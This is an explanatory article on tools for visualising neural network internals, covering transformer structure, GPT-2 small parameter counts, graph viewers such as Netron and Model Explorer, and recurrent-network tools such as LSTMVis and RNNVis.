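# Visualisation tools for inspecting neural network internals

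## What is inside a network, and at what levels tools show it

Visualisation tools for neural networks are programs that draw the parts of a network, or the numbers it computes while it runs. A neural network is a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which a training program sets by working through examples. These numbers have no labels, so printing them all would not show an engineer why a language model finished a sentence with "Rome". The tools display a selection of the numbers in a form that makes patterns easier to see. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) surveyed the field when most of it still dealt with image networks. It sorted the reasons for using such tools into four: understanding how a model reaches its outputs, finding and fixing its faults, choosing between models, and teaching. Much of the work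 since then has been on language models.

For someone choosing a tool, the most important difference is usually granularity, the smallest part of the network that a tool shows separately.

### Weights, activations and layers

The basic computing unit of a network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed rule called the activation function. For example, a unit might have two inputs with weights 2 and −1, and an activation function that changes negative sums to 0 and leaves other sums unchanged. Inputs of 3 and 4 give 6 − 4 = 2, so the output is 2. Inputs of 1 and 4 give 2 − 4 = −2, so the output is 0. This output, called the unit's activation, can change with the inputs even when the weights stay the same.

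Training sets a network's weights, which then stay fixed, but the network computes new activations for each input. A visualisation of the weights therefore describes the model whatever the input, while one of the activations shows how the model processes a particular sentence or photograph.

Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of an earlier one as its inputs. Software stores a layer's weights as a matrix and computes all of its units in one multiplication. A model file therefore contains arrays and the operations on them, not a list of units. The computation graph is a diagram of those operations, with lines for the data that pass between them. Hohman and colleagues treat this graph and the trained weights as separate things to display, since two models with the same graph can behave quite differently.

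Text is a problem for a plain stack of layers because the meaning of a word depends on the words before it. A recurrent network processes text one word at a time and keeps a vector, its hidden state, which it updates at each word using the previous hidden state and the new word. Each coordinate of this vector is a hidden unit, and its values over a text form a curve. For a text of 1,000 words, a network with 200 hidden units produces 200 curves of 1,000 points each. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and Pfister, 2016) presents a tool based on these curves for the most common kind of recurrent network, the LSTM (long short-term memory). Earlier researchers who studied the curves had found some interpretable patterns, but also a lot of noise.

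### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate vector for each position in the text. Researchers have demonstrated a large share of the tools on GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 small's vectors have 768 coordinates and pass through 12 layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which move information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position on its own.

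Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result. Leaving out a normalisation step that comes before each part, a layer does this to the vector *h* at a position:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attention}(h), \qquad h'' = h' + \mathrm{FeedForward}(h')$$

The attention term also draws on the vectors at other positions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream and describe it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. They also show that the heads of a layer work independently and that their outputs add up. In GPT-2 small, the final vector at a position is therefore, apart from some constants, a sum of 157 terms: the starting vector, the outputs of 144 heads and the outputs of 12 feed-forward blocks. Several kinds of display depend on being able to split this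 sum and measure each term.

After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector into one score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, and a further step turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The model does this at every position, including those in the middle of the prompt, where the next token is already known. Newcomers find this odd, and Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, a teaching tool, report that an unplanned discussion of it took up much of a workshop with thirteen philosophy graduate students. Getting used to it helps in reading the many displays that have a row or column of predictions for every position.

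The feed-forward block in GPT-2 small has a single inner layer (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). The block expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies the activation function to each, and shrinks the result back to 768. Each of the 3,072 inner units has one set of weights that determines when it becomes active and another that determines what it adds to the residual stream.

### How a head computes attention

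At every position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three of its weight matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then works out how much each position should draw on each of the others. Vig (2019), in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, the paper behind the attention viewer BertViz, gives the formula in a form close to this:

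$$\alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right) = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here α<sub>ij</sub> is the attention weight, the share that position *i* gives to position *j*. The query *q<sub>i</sub>* belongs to the position that gathers information, and the key *k<sub>j</sub>* to the position it may gather from. The dot means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the products, so the result is large when the vectors point the same way. The letter *d* is the number of coordinates in a query or key. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so every weight is between 0 and 1 and the weights for one position *i* add up to 1.

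The sum over *m* covers the positions that *i* can attend to. In GPT-2 these are *i* itself and everything before it, a restriction called the causal mask, so a grid of GPT-2's attention weights is always half empty. In BERT, a Google model that analyses whole sentences rather than continuing them, the sum covers every position.

Without the division by √*d*, most attention pictures would show nearly all the weight on one position. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if the coordinates of queries and keys have a variance of about 1, their dot product has a variance of about *d*. GPT-2 small has *d* = 64, so typical scores would differ by around 8, which softmax turns into a ratio of almost 3,000 to 1. Dividing by √64 = 8 reduces the typical difference to 1 and the ratio to about 2.7 to 1. The transformer's inventors added the factor to help training, because they suspected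 that nearly all-or-nothing weights leave the training program with almost no signal to learn from.

The head then uses the attention weights to take a weighted average of the *value* vectors, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that queries and keys determine where information comes from, separately from the values and output matrix, which determine what information arrives. A picture of attention weights shows only where the information comes from. A head may give a position a weight of 0.9 and still carry over a vector close to zero.

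### Counting the units

*Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) describes GPT-2 small as having 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 feed-forward neurons, vectors of 768 coordinates, and about 124 million weights in total. That makes 144 heads and 36,864 neurons. The attention part of each layer has four 768 × 768 matrices, which together hold 2.36 million weights, and the feed-forward block has two 768 × 3,072 matrices, which hold 4.72 million. Across 12 layers, these matrices hold 84,934,656 weights, exactly the parameter count that *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) lists in the model's configuration. The table of starting vectors for the 50,257 tokens adds another 38.6 million, and position vectors and small constants make up the rest. Feed-forward blocks therefore hold two thirds of the weights in every layer, and a tool that draws only attention doesn't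 show them.

The number of activations depends on the length of the text. In GPT-2 small, a sentence of ten tokens produces 7,920 attention weights and 368,640 neuron activations. A text of 1,024 tokens, the longest the model accepts, produces about 76 million attention weights and 38 million neuron activations. Attention weights overtake neuron activations because the number of pairs of positions grows with the square of the length.

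GPT-2 small is a tiny model. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the dimensions of six larger ones, including Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers with 64 heads and 28,672 neurons each. That is 5,120 heads and nearly 2.3 million neurons in total. No screen can show all of these at once, so every tool has to merge units, leave some out, or show a few at a time.

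| Smallest unit shown | Number in GPT-2 small | What a reader can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Operation or matrix | 72 large matrices in the layers | How the model is wired and whether the shapes fit |
| Layer | 12 | How a prediction changes with depth |
| Attention head | 144 | Which positions draw on which |
| Neuron | 36,864 | Which texts make a unit active, and what it adds |
| Learned feature | Depends on the second model | Patterns spread over many neurons |

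The rows run from coarse to fine, though not strictly by size. Operations come first because a display of them gives no information about any particular text and shows the twelve heads of a layer as one multiplication, which makes it the coarsest view of what the model does. Ordering by size would swap the top two rows, since a layer contains several operations.

A learned feature, the bottom row, is a direction in the space of activations that a second model has been trained to pick out. It is not a smaller piece of the network than a neuron, and it may involve hundreds of neurons at once. Such a unit is useful because neurons' signals overlap. By the last layer of GPT-2 small, 36,864 neurons have added their outputs to a stream of only 768 coordinates, or 48 neurons per coordinate, so some overlap must occur. The stream's coordinates are not natural units either. Elhage and colleagues point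 out that, setting the normalisation steps aside, one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices around it to match, and get a model that behaves the same. There is therefore no special reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. There is somewhat more reason to expect it of a feed-forward neuron, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would change the result.

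The most useful level of detail depends on the task. Seeing 36,864 individual neurons doesn't help someone check whether a file has converted properly, while a view that shows only twelve layers gives little information about which part of a model supplied a fact.

### What "neuron" means in different tools

The word "neuron" can mislead anyone comparing results across tools, because its meaning varies. In most recent work, it means an inner unit of a feed-forward block. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* uses this definition and counts neurons by multiplying the number of layers by the inner width, which gives 36,864 for GPT-2 small.

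In BertViz's "neuron view", a neuron is one coordinate of a query or key vector. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019), an earlier description of the view, states that each of these vectors has 64 coordinates. The coordinates belong to a single attention head, not to the feed-forward block. If a BertViz picture suggests that a few neurons make a head favour nearby words, those neurons will not appear in a catalogue of feed-forward units.

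In *VISIT*, a tool that draws the flow of a prediction as a graph, Katz and Belinkov (2023) use "neuron" to mean a row or column of a weight matrix. Such a neuron is a list of weights that stays fixed after training, and an input changes only the number that multiplies it. An ordinary feed-forward unit corresponds to two of these neurons, a column of the block's first matrix and a row of its second. GPT-2 small has 110,592 neurons by this definition, counted across all six matrices in each layer, which is three times the usual figure.

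Older surveys define neurons even more loosely. Hohman and colleagues define a neuron as any computing unit that can apply an activation function, which would also include the units of image and recurrent networks.

### Three questions to ask of any display

Two displays can look alike but mean different things. Before trusting either, it helps to ask what the unit is, what a line or a colour stands for, and whether the display covers the weights, one input, or a whole dataset.

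Asking which unit a tool shows also helps identify what it merges or omits. VISIT works at the level of single neurons but draws only the strongest connections at each step, and Katz and Belinkov acknowledge that the less active neurons it leaves out may matter to the prediction.

How far a finding generalises depends on how many inputs the tool covers. BertViz draws the attention weights for one text, so a striking line may be specific to that text. *AttentionViz* (2023) describes a tool that plots queries and keys from many inputs together, with a small panel for each of 144 heads. These plots can show patterns that appear across many inputs, but they make any single input hard to follow. A computation graph doesn't show how the network processes any particular input.

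The meaning of lines and colours causes the most trouble, and the unit with weights 2 and −1 shows why. With inputs 3 and 4, it again outputs 2. Someone drawing a line from each input to the unit has to decide how thick each line should be.

| What the thickness stands for | Line from the first input | Line from the second input |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −1 |
| Activation arriving along the line | 3 | 4 |
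| Computed contribution (weight × activation) | 6 | −4 |
| Change in output when the input is set to zero | −2 | +4 |

The first line is thicker if thickness shows weight or contribution, and the second is thicker if it shows activation or tested effect. (Removing the second input raises the sum by 4, to 6. Removing the first lowers the sum to −4, which the activation function turns into 0, so the output drops by only 2.) All four drawings are correct, and a caption that just calls the thickness "importance" could describe any of them.

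Real tools use most of these conventions. In BertViz, line thickness shows an attention weight, which is an activation in the broad sense of a number computed for this input. Colour in its neuron view shows sign and size, with blue for positive and orange for negative. VISIT uses width for the scores that determine what it draws, and colour for the rank that the model's output layer would give the final prediction if it decoded that node's vector. Hohman and colleagues found that many drawings of small networks use thickness for weights.

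Only the last row of the table involves a test. Ablation removes a component, or sets its output to zero, and measures how the model's output changes. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one text into a run on another and measures how the second run's output changes. Lincroft and colleagues note that techniques that only read a model's internal state show what the model represents, while techniques that alter the state show what it uses. BertViz and VISIT draw what they read, so their pictures can suggest causes that still need to be tested.

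### Displays made for teaching

Some displays are designed to explain how transformers work in general, and they show the parts described above in operation. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Explainer*, run GPT-2 small live in the user's browser. The learner types a sentence, follows its vectors as coloured bands through one layer and one head at a time, and can open up each step of the attention formula. The width of a band represents the number of coordinates in the vector, so it doesn't indicate importance. In their study of 90 non-experts, people who used the tool got 73.3 per cent of the quiz questions right, significantly more than people who had a blog post or a video. Kasner and Dušek (2026), in *AnimatedLLM*, play back results computed in advance from several open models, including Olmo 3 and Qwen 3. This lets them show newer models and the training process, but the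 learner doesn't run a model. PatchLens runs the model live on a remote server, which allows for models as large as Llama-3.1-405B. When Lincroft and colleagues compared it with Transformer Explainer on 61 non-experts, 21 of the 32 PatchLens users wrote a prompt from scratch, against 1 of 29 for the other tool. PatchLens users averaged 7.44 out of 13 on the knowledge test and Transformer Explainer users 8.66, but the difference is too uncertain to show which tool teaches more. None of the three is much help to someone investigating their own model. Transformer Explainer runs only GPT-2 small, AnimatedLLM shows text generation and training but offers no way to search for the cause of a prediction, and PatchLens patches one location in one pair of prompts at a time, whereas a researcher would test many layers, positions and prompts.

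## Checking how a model is built with a graph viewer

Netron, an open-source viewer by Lutz Roeder, opens a saved model file and draws its computation graph, with operations as boxes and the arrays that pass between them as lines. Netron doesn't run the model, so an engineer can check how it is built without an input or a machine powerful enough to run it. The README on GitHub lists a browser version, desktop programs for macOS, Linux and Windows, and a Python package.

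A viewer can do this because some file formats store the graph as data. *Towards Efficient Visual Simplification of Computational Graphs in Deep Neural Networks* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the function *m* = (*x* + *y*) · ln *z* as an example. A file for it would list three operations: an addition that takes *x* and *y*, a logarithm that takes *z*, and a multiplication that takes the two results. Each entry names its inputs and outputs, and the viewer draws a line wherever one operation's output has the same name as another's input. In a network, the inputs are arrays, and many of them hold trained weights.

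Netron is a poor way to learn how training works. In *NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026), 31 graduate students tried seven visualisation tools for five to seven minutes each, and Netron got the lowest average usability score, 59.76 out of 100, and the widest spread of scores. The study was a test of Sharma and Rawassizadeh's own tool, which animates training, and the students had no model file to check, so the result is weak evidence of Netron's value to an engineer.

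### Files with a graph and files without one

PyPI's *netron 9.3.5*, the package page for the version current in November 2026, lists fourteen supported formats. Four are from the PyTorch family (PyTorch, TorchScript, torch.export and ExecuTorch) and two are from TensorFlow (TensorFlow and TensorFlow Lite). The others are ONNX, Keras, Caffe, Darknet, OpenVINO, Apple's Core ML, and two formats for bare arrays, NumPy and Safetensors. Eight more formats have experimental support, including JAX, MLIR and GGUF, which is popular for running language models on personal computers. The list changes between releases. PyPI listed TensorFlow and TorchScript as experimental in version 9.0.0, and TensorFlow.js has since been removed.

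What Netron can draw depends on what the file contains. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is a common format for moving models between programs. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) describes its specification as having three parts: a definition of a computation graph, a set of data types and a set of built-in operators. An ONNX file records both the graph and the weights. PyTorch, the framework that 89 per cent of the engineers in the paper's survey used, builds a new graph on each run. Its converter to ONNX therefore traces the model by passing a sample input through it and recording the operations that take place. If the model can take a different path for other inputs, a plain trace will miss that path and the viewer won't show it.

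A Safetensors file contains arrays but no operations, so Netron can display the arrays and their names but has no graph to draw. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the first eight bytes hold the length of a header, the header lists each array's name, number type, shape and location, and the rest of the file holds the arrays. For a 768 × 3,072 matrix of 32-bit numbers, the start and end locations should be 768 × 3,072 × 4 = 9,437,184 bytes apart. A name like "mlp" suggests where an array belongs in the network, but only the program that loads the file determines how the model uses the array.

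### Counting the parameters of one block

One layer of GPT-2 small, usually called a block, is a good exercise because its numbers are small enough to add up by hand. A listing of the model's arrays on GitHub gives the shapes for the first block, and Modular's *Feed-forward network (MLP)* confirms that both steps of the feed-forward part include a bias. Each output has its own bias, a trained number that the network adds after a multiplication.

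| Part of the block | Matrix | Numbers in the matrix | Other trained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | 768 × 2,304 | 1,769,472 | 2,304 |
| Attention output | 768 × 768 | 589,824 | 768 |
| Feed-forward, first step | 768 × 3,072 | 2,359,296 | 3,072 |
| Feed-forward, second step | 3,072 × 768 | 2,359,296 | 768 |
| Two layer norms | none | 0 | 3,072 |
| Total | | 7,077,888 | 9,984 |

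The layer norms are the normalisation steps before the attention and feed-forward parts. Each has a scale and a shift for each of the 768 coordinates, so the two layer norms have 4 × 768 = 3,072 parameters. The block's total is 7,077,888 + 9,984 = 7,087,872 parameters. Twelve blocks have 85,054,464. Adding the token vectors (38,597,376), the position vectors (786,432) and a final layer norm (1,536) gives 124,439,808 for the whole model.

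The file has four matrices per block, rather than the six in a mathematical description, because GPT-2's code computes queries, keys and values in one multiplication. The combined matrix has 2,304 columns, made up of three sets of 768, and each set holds twelve heads of 64 columns side by side. The matrix's shape doesn't show where one head ends and the next begins.

The listing also contains an array called "attn.bias" with the shape 1 × 1 × 1,024 × 1,024. This is GPT-2's causal mask, not a bias in the sense used above. TextFlint's *Source code for transformers.models.gpt2.modeling_gpt2* shows the program filling it with a triangle of ones. Training never changes it, so including it in the parameter count gives 8,136,448 for the block, about 15 per cent too many.

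### What a faulty export looks like

Suppose an engineer converts GPT-2 small for use on a phone and opens the result in a viewer. If the first feed-forward matrix has the shape 3,072 × 768 instead of 768 × 3,072, something has swapped its rows and columns. The swap may be deliberate. Modular's *Weight adaptation* explains that GPT-2's files store such matrices with the input dimension first, while Modular's own software expects the output dimension first and swaps them on loading. To tell whether the swap is a mistake, the engineer has to look at the operation that uses the matrix, because a vector of 768 numbers can't multiply a 3,072 × 768 matrix unless the operation swaps the dimensions back.

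A transposition error is harder to catch in the attention output matrix. The matrix is 768 × 768, so transposing it doesn't change its shape. If an exporter transposes it by mistake, every shape in the file still fits and the parameter count is still 7,087,872, so the error shows only in the model's outputs.

A missing operation also leaves the parameter count unchanged. Between the two feed-forward matrices, GPT-2 applies an activation function called GELU, which has no trained numbers. A correct graph would show a multiplication, a bias addition, the GELU, a second multiplication and another bias addition. The GELU may appear as one box or as a string of simpler ones, including a tanh. Without it, the two multiplications have only a bias between them, so they amount to a single, simpler one and the 3,072 neurons serve no purpose. The engineer can also check the additions to the residual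 stream, each of which should appear as a line that bypasses the attention or feed-forward part and joins its output at an addition. A Safetensors file would not reveal a missing GELU or a missing residual addition.

Some differences are harmless. Jajal and colleagues show a PyTorch model whose single "max" operation becomes two in ONNX, ArgMax and ReduceMax, because the two systems have different sets of operators. GPT-2's Safetensors file has no separate output matrix for producing the logits because, as Modular explains, the model reuses its table of token vectors. Leaving out the duplicate saves 38.6 million parameters on disk. Opening both versions of a model side by side helps separate faults from harmless changes. In *Visualizing Model*, the game-engine company Unity recommends using Netron this way to compare an ONNX model with the version Unity's software has imported.

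A model's graph is worth checking after the model is converted to another format. Jajal and colleagues studied 200 resolved fault reports for the two main converters to ONNX. In 112 cases the converter crashed, which an engineer would notice. In 65 it produced a formally valid file that computed the wrong thing. Problems with types, such as an operator that handles the wrong kind of number, caused 30 of those 65, and problems with array shapes caused another 11. A viewer displays operators, types and shapes, so it would have shown some of these 41 faults, though the study did not test how many a person would spot.

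### Keeping a large graph readable

Drawing every operation is practical only for small models. Most viewers use a layered layout called the Sugiyama method. It places the operations in rows that follow the direction of the data, then reorders each row so that fewer lines cross. Pan and colleagues counted 5,698 nodes and 7,340 edges in the graph of one version of BERT. On their PC with 16 GB of memory, VisualDL, a viewer that uses Netron's graph code, ran out of memory before it could draw the graph.

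The graph visualiser in TensorBoard, the monitoring tool for Google's TensorFlow framework, was an early attempt to solve this. Wongsuphasawat, Smilkov and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Dataflow Graphs of Deep Learning Models in TensorFlow*, changed the graph before laying it out. Their talk on the tool goes through the steps:

1. The program moves constants and logging operations out of the main drawing. Each connects to only one other operation, so removing it breaks no path.
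2. It groups operations by name. TensorFlow programmers can give operations names like folder paths, such as "weights/read" and "weights/Assign", and the visualiser puts everything under "weights" into one box that opens with a click.
3. It merges all the lines between two groups into one. It can then lay out each group separately, which is faster and keeps the rest of the picture stable when a group opens.
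4. It moves highly connected helpers, such as the operations that compute gradients or save the model, to a panel at the side. These connect to nearly every layer and would cover the drawing in lines. Small icons mark where the connections were, and users can put the helpers back.

The visualiser also highlights groups with identical structure, so a reader can see that a network repeats a module. According to Wongsuphasawat and colleagues, one user at Google found the visualiser useful "to verify that we got what we intended" from layers of functions and settings. Many users kept renaming operations until the picture matched their idea of the model. That makes the picture easier to explain to a colleague, but because the boxes reflect the programmer's names, they are not evidence that the trained network divides its computation in the same way.

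Grouping operations by name can make a graph appear to contain loops that don't exist. If operation A feeds C, and D feeds B, there is no loop. But if the names put A with B and C with D, the two collapsed groups appear to feed each other. Pan and colleagues wrote a program that finds such loops and splits one of the groups. Their viewer, part of a toolkit called MindInsight, also collapses repeated structures into a single stack labelled with a number, which suits transformers because their layers are all alike. With two levels of BERT's groups open, TensorBoard showed over 4,000 elements and their viewer fewer than 100. In one usage example, a developer used the graph and timing data to find the slowest operation in a small image network. It used 32-bit numbers where a similar operation used 16-bit ones. Changing this and retraining the network cut the operation's time from 169 to 110 microseconds.

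Google's newer viewer, Model Explorer, keeps the nested groups but changes how the computer draws them. Li and Jin (2024), in *Model Explorer*, explain that it lays out a group only when the user opens it, so it can load a large model without laying out the whole graph. It then draws with the graphics processor, using methods from 3D games, such as drawing many copies of one shape at once. Li and Jin report a smooth 60 frames per second for 50,000 nodes and 5,000 edges on a 2019 MacBook Pro. However, the graph was random and had very few edges. Since 5,000 edges can touch at most 10,000 nodes, at least 40,000 nodes had no connections. At BERT's ratio of edges to nodes, a graph of that size would have about 64,000 edges. The demonstration shows that the program can draw and move many nodes, but not how well it handles densely connected graphs.

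Model Explorer opens fewer file types than Netron. Arm's *Inspect model artifacts and runtime profiles with Google Model Explorer* lists built-in support for TensorFlow, TensorFlow Lite, TensorFlow.js, MLIR and exported PyTorch programs. ONNX files need an add-on, described in PyPI's *Model Explorer ONNX Adapter*. The add-on draws extra boxes for a graph's inputs and stored weights, although ONNX treats these as values, not operations. Two viewers can therefore show different numbers of boxes for the same file.

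### What the graph leaves out

Katz and Belinkov considered basing VISIT on the computation graph but decided against it. They argue that tools like Netron work at the scale of whole matrices and usually produce "huge, almost unreadable" graphs that don't show the values passing between the matrices or the effect of those values. They built their own graphs from a single run of the model instead.

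Collapsible groups partly address the complaint about size. The complaint about values is valid if the aim is to explain a prediction, because GPT-2 small has the same graph for every prompt.

An engineer checking an exported model needs to know things like whether a matrix is 768 × 3,072, whether a GELU follows it and whether the file stores its weights as 8-bit integers. These properties are set in the file and are the same for every input, so displaying activation values would only add clutter.

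A graph viewer can only partly check quantisation, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. The viewer can show which arrays have fewer bits, but someone has to run the model to find out how much accuracy it has lost. Model Explorer can import such measurements and use them to colour the graph. In Li and Jin's example, the colours show the average squared error at each operation between a quantised model and the original. Users saw that quality dropped near the bottom of the graph and adjusted their quantisation method. Wright and Yang (2024) report in *Model Explorer* that teams at Google used the viewer for this kind of work on Gemini Nano, a language model that runs on phones.

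A conversion also needs a test that runs both versions, since inspecting shapes can't reveal that a square matrix was wrongly transposed. Jajal and colleagues gave original and converted models the same inputs and counted a conversion as wrong if any output number differed by 10<sup>−7</sup> or more. By this standard, 20 of 1,605 real models and 320 of 3,544 randomly generated models were converted wrongly. The threshold is strict (the program that generated the random models uses 10<sup>−3</sup>), so some of these differences would hardly matter in practice. When a difference does matter, the engineer can compare the two graphs operation by operation in the viewer.

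## Following hidden units through a text in a recurrent network

LSTMVis shows what a recurrent network computes for a particular text, which a graph viewer does not. Strobelt and colleagues released it in June 2016. It reads values saved by another program, so it works with any network that produces a vector at each step.

An LSTM keeps two vectors, a cell state that holds its longer-term memory and a hidden state that it computes from the cell state and uses for its output. LSTMVis can plot either, and Strobelt and colleagues found the cell state easier to work with. Their paper uses "hidden states" for both vectors and also for single hidden units.

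### From a phrase to its matches

An analysis with LSTMVis has four steps:

1. The tool draws each hidden unit as a line, with the words along the horizontal axis and the unit's value on the vertical axis.
2. The user drags across a phrase and sets a threshold. A unit is "on" at a word if its value is at or above the threshold, and the tool selects the units that are on at every word of the phrase. In one example the phrase is "a little prince", and raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 leaves fewer units.
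3. The user can also require the units to be off at the word before the phrase, the word after it, or both. In the example, this removes units that were already on at "of" or stayed on at the full stop. Such units may have little to do with the phrase itself.
4. The tool searches a dataset for stretches of text where a similar set of units is on, and lists the best 50, one per row. The user can colour the words by part of speech or another annotation to see what the matches have in common.

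The search needs a definition of "similar". Call the selected units *S*<sub>1</sub>. For a stretch of text from word *a* to word *b*, the tool collects the units that are on throughout:

$$S_2 = \{\,c : h_{t,c} \ge \ell \ \text{ for all } a \le t \le b\,\}$$

Here *h<sub>t,c</sub>* is the value of unit *c* at word *t*, and ℓ is the threshold. The tool ranks stretches by how many units *S*<sub>1</sub> and *S*<sub>2</sub> share. It breaks ties in favour of the smaller union, meaning the fewest units in the two sets together, and breaks any remaining ties by length. Suppose the user's phrase has selected units 3, 17 and 42:

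| Units on in the candidate | Shared units | Units in the union | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 17, 42, 51 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 3, 17, 42, 88, 90 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 3, 17 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The first two candidates share all three units with the phrase, and the first ranks higher because it has only one extra unit. The last has no extra units but ranks below both, because the ranking considers overlap before extra units. It would also rank below a stretch where units 3, 17 and 42 were on together with 200 others. A high rank therefore means that the selected units are on, but the rest of the network's state may be quite different.

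The datasets typically have more than a million words, so scoring every possible stretch would take too long. The tool first discards stretches in which too few of the selected units are on.

### Why lines and not a heatmap

Earlier visualisations of hidden states were usually heatmaps, with a row for each unit, a column for each word and colour showing the value. Strobelt and colleagues built a prototype like this but abandoned it for three reasons. Heatmaps become hard to use as the number of units grows. They show the values, which are the most important information, by colour, which people judge less accurately than position. They also place units next to each other, which suggests a relationship, although the order of units in the vector is arbitrary.

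Drawing each hidden unit as a line avoids the problem of how to order the units, because all the lines share one pair of axes. In an early version, users made selections by marking a range of values on the plot for each word. This was slow for long phrases and drew attention away from the text, so the designers had users select the words instead and treated each value as either on or off.

Line plots also get cluttered, and Strobelt and colleagues found them hard to analyse as a whole with more than about 500 units. They tested automatic ways to simplify the plot, such as reducing the units to fewer dimensions, but the results were harder to interpret because they were no longer directly connected to the data. Overviews of a whole dataset revealed few patterns. LSTMVis therefore relies on the user to start with a promising phrase, and it offers little help to someone who doesn't have one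 in mind.

### What users found with LSTMVis

The first trial used an artificial language with a known pattern. Its strings consist of parentheses, nested up to four deep, and digits that give the nesting level at their position. Strobelt and colleagues trained an LSTM with two layers of 300 units to predict the next symbol. The lines moved mostly at parentheses. When the researchers selected an opening parenthesis followed by a 4, several units were on there and at other places with four levels of nesting, and the search returned level-four stretches of various lengths. This is a good check that the tool can find an existing pattern, but an easy one, since the digits directly give the nesting level that the researchers were looking for.

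An LSTM with two layers of 650 units was trained only to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with grammatical annotations. The annotations were not used in training. Selecting the phrase "a very marked improvement", and requiring the units active during it to turn off afterwards, returned only noun phrases, which began with different words. Selecting a stretch that began with "has invited" returned verb phrases.

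Fifty matches to a hand-picked phrase are weak evidence, and Strobelt and colleagues say that the tool can't confirm such a hypothesis by itself. They followed it up outside the tool by recording which units were on throughout each noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated part of the corpus. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, and plotted the phrases along two of these directions. The noun phrases and verb phrases largely separated. This is much better evidence because it covers all the phrases, not only those the search ranked highest. It shows that the on–off patterns contain information about the type of phrase, though the network may not use this information to predict the next word. Some of the separation could also come from particular words, since "the" often starts a noun phrase and never starts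 a verb phrase.

A genomics researcher used LSTMVis to debug a partly recurrent, partly convolutional network that he had trained on a DNA sequence of 2.3 billion base pairs to predict where proteins bind. The plots showed that one layer was using very few of its units and that another contained artefacts from a badly aligned convolutional layer. He could see both without working out what any unit meant. At his suggestion or after talks with him, the developers added zooming, axes that adjust to each layer's range of values, and support for any number of annotation tracks below the sequence.

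Single units were easiest to interpret in music. Strobelt and colleagues trained an LSTM on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs to predict the next chord. They found units that came on at the start of a common progression and went off when it resolved. One of them tracked versions of I–V–vi–IV, which in C major is C, G, A minor and F. The paper shows selected examples and doesn't count how often these units came on elsewhere, so it's unclear how specific they were.

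In text and DNA, single units rarely had a clear meaning, except those for quotation marks, brackets and commas. Someone looking through a language model's hidden units for a "noun unit" will probably not find one, even though groups of units distinguish noun phrases well.

Strobelt and colleagues monitored the use of LSTMVis after its release, but didn't run a controlled test of whether it leads people to correct conclusions. About 5,600 people visited the website in the first week. After 300 days the site had about 19,500 page views, but only around 10 per cent of users had tried the online demo, and most of those stayed with the examples from the introductory video. Around 400 programmers had marked the code as a favourite, and more than 95 had copied it to make changes. Other researchers used the tool on models of business processes and of vague language in privacy policies.

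### Grouping units and words in RNNVis

RNNVis groups hidden units because single units are hard to interpret. In *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that each word changes almost every unit and that each unit responds to many words. They criticise LSTMVis's line plot as unsuitable for hundreds or thousands of units. RNNVis first computes each unit's expected response to each word, which is the average change in the unit when the network reads that word. If a unit rises from 0.1 to 0.5 at one "not" and from 0.3 to 0.5 at another, its expected response to "not" is (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.3. An algorithm then sorts units and words into matching clusters. The tool draws unit clusters as blocks of small squares and word clusters as word clouds, with lines for the average response between them. It can display up to 2,000 units in 20 clusters.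 RNNVis also keeps the sign of a response, so it can distinguish two units in one of its test models that both responded to verbs like "buy" and "sell", but in opposite directions. LSTMVis counts a unit as on only when its value is high, so it would miss a unit that goes strongly negative.

Word clouds helped to find a fault in the training data of a small recurrent network, which Ming and colleagues had trained on 20,000 restaurant reviews to tell positive from negative. The cloud of negative words didn't include "bad" or "worst", although both were in the data. This led an expert to check the training set, which had about three positive reviews for every negative one. After the researchers balanced the data and retrained the network, the missing words appeared and test accuracy rose from 88.6 to 91.9 per cent. The balancing may have changed the test reviews as well, in which case the two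 figures aren't directly comparable. A count of the labels would also have revealed the imbalance. Because the word clouds show averages, they hide the effect of context. To see that the network responded to "though" differently in two sentences, the expert had to use a separate view that follows one sentence at a time.

### Asking "what if" with Seq2Seq-Vis

LSTMVis and RNNVis show the values a network has computed but do not let users change them to see what happens. *Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) added this ability for sequence-to-sequence models, which turn one sequence into another and were then the standard approach to machine translation. The tool connects to a running model, so it can send the model an altered input and display the new result.

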